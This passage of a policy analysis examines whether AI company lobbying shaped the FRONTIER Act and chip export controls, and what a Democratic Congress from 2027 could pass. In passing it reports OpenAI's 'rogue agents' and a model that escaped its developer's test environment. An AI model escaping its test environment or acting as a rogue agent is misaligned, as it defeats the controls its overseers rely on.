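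Incident reporting may be another case of a company following lawmakers. OpenAI's June proposal covered only incidents involving deployed models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical incident, which includes loss of control, has no such limit, and Lehane's September request dropped it. However, OpenAI's own rogue agents probably had more to do with that change than the bill.

The changes between June and July are more informative, since both texts are public. The sponsors narrowed preemption after unions, consumer advocates and safety groups attacked it. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the model that had escaped its developer's test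 environment that week. None of the six mentioned advice from companies, but politicians seldom mention such advice.

One change did match OpenAI's June proposal, when audits went from twice a year to once a year. But Illinois's bill also had yearly audits. The sponsors added continuous assessment for the largest developers, so any lobbying by OpenAI for lighter checks failed.

Chip controls show how a company can get what it wants for reasons unrelated to its lobbying. Amodei had called for tighter controls in July. In November a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew attention to how the Commerce Department had policed sales to China. Licensing records showed that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that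 the department issued an interim rule and that members of both parties pushed for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Anthropic's lobbying may have made some members receptive, but the scandal explains the timing much better.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. The FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to introduce them again.

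Investigations are the easiest thing for the new majority to deliver, because a committee can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have promised inquiries into AI companies, chip sales, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. These could produce emails and drafts showing who asked for which clause.

It is less clear who would write a law. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' powers. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House and Senate committee. Schumer hadn't taken a position on the joint committee.

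Democrats also lack the votes to pass a law alone. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump has not said that he would veto a bill like the FRONTIER Act, but his promises not to hinder the industry make a veto of any strict safety law plausible. He would find it harder to reject a bill that wrote the accord's four layers into law and overrode state rules, since he has endorsed both ideas.

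It is also uncertain how much pressure voters will put on either party. More than half of respondents in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard is possible.

The companies will probably have to concede more to get preemption than they would have in 2025. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments, which gives them another way to regulate AI if Congress does nothing. California added more AI laws in September, including one that sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators. But three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, so some in the party are willing to trade state powers for strong enough federal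 duties. Without such a trade, New York's frontier law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's audits begin a year later.
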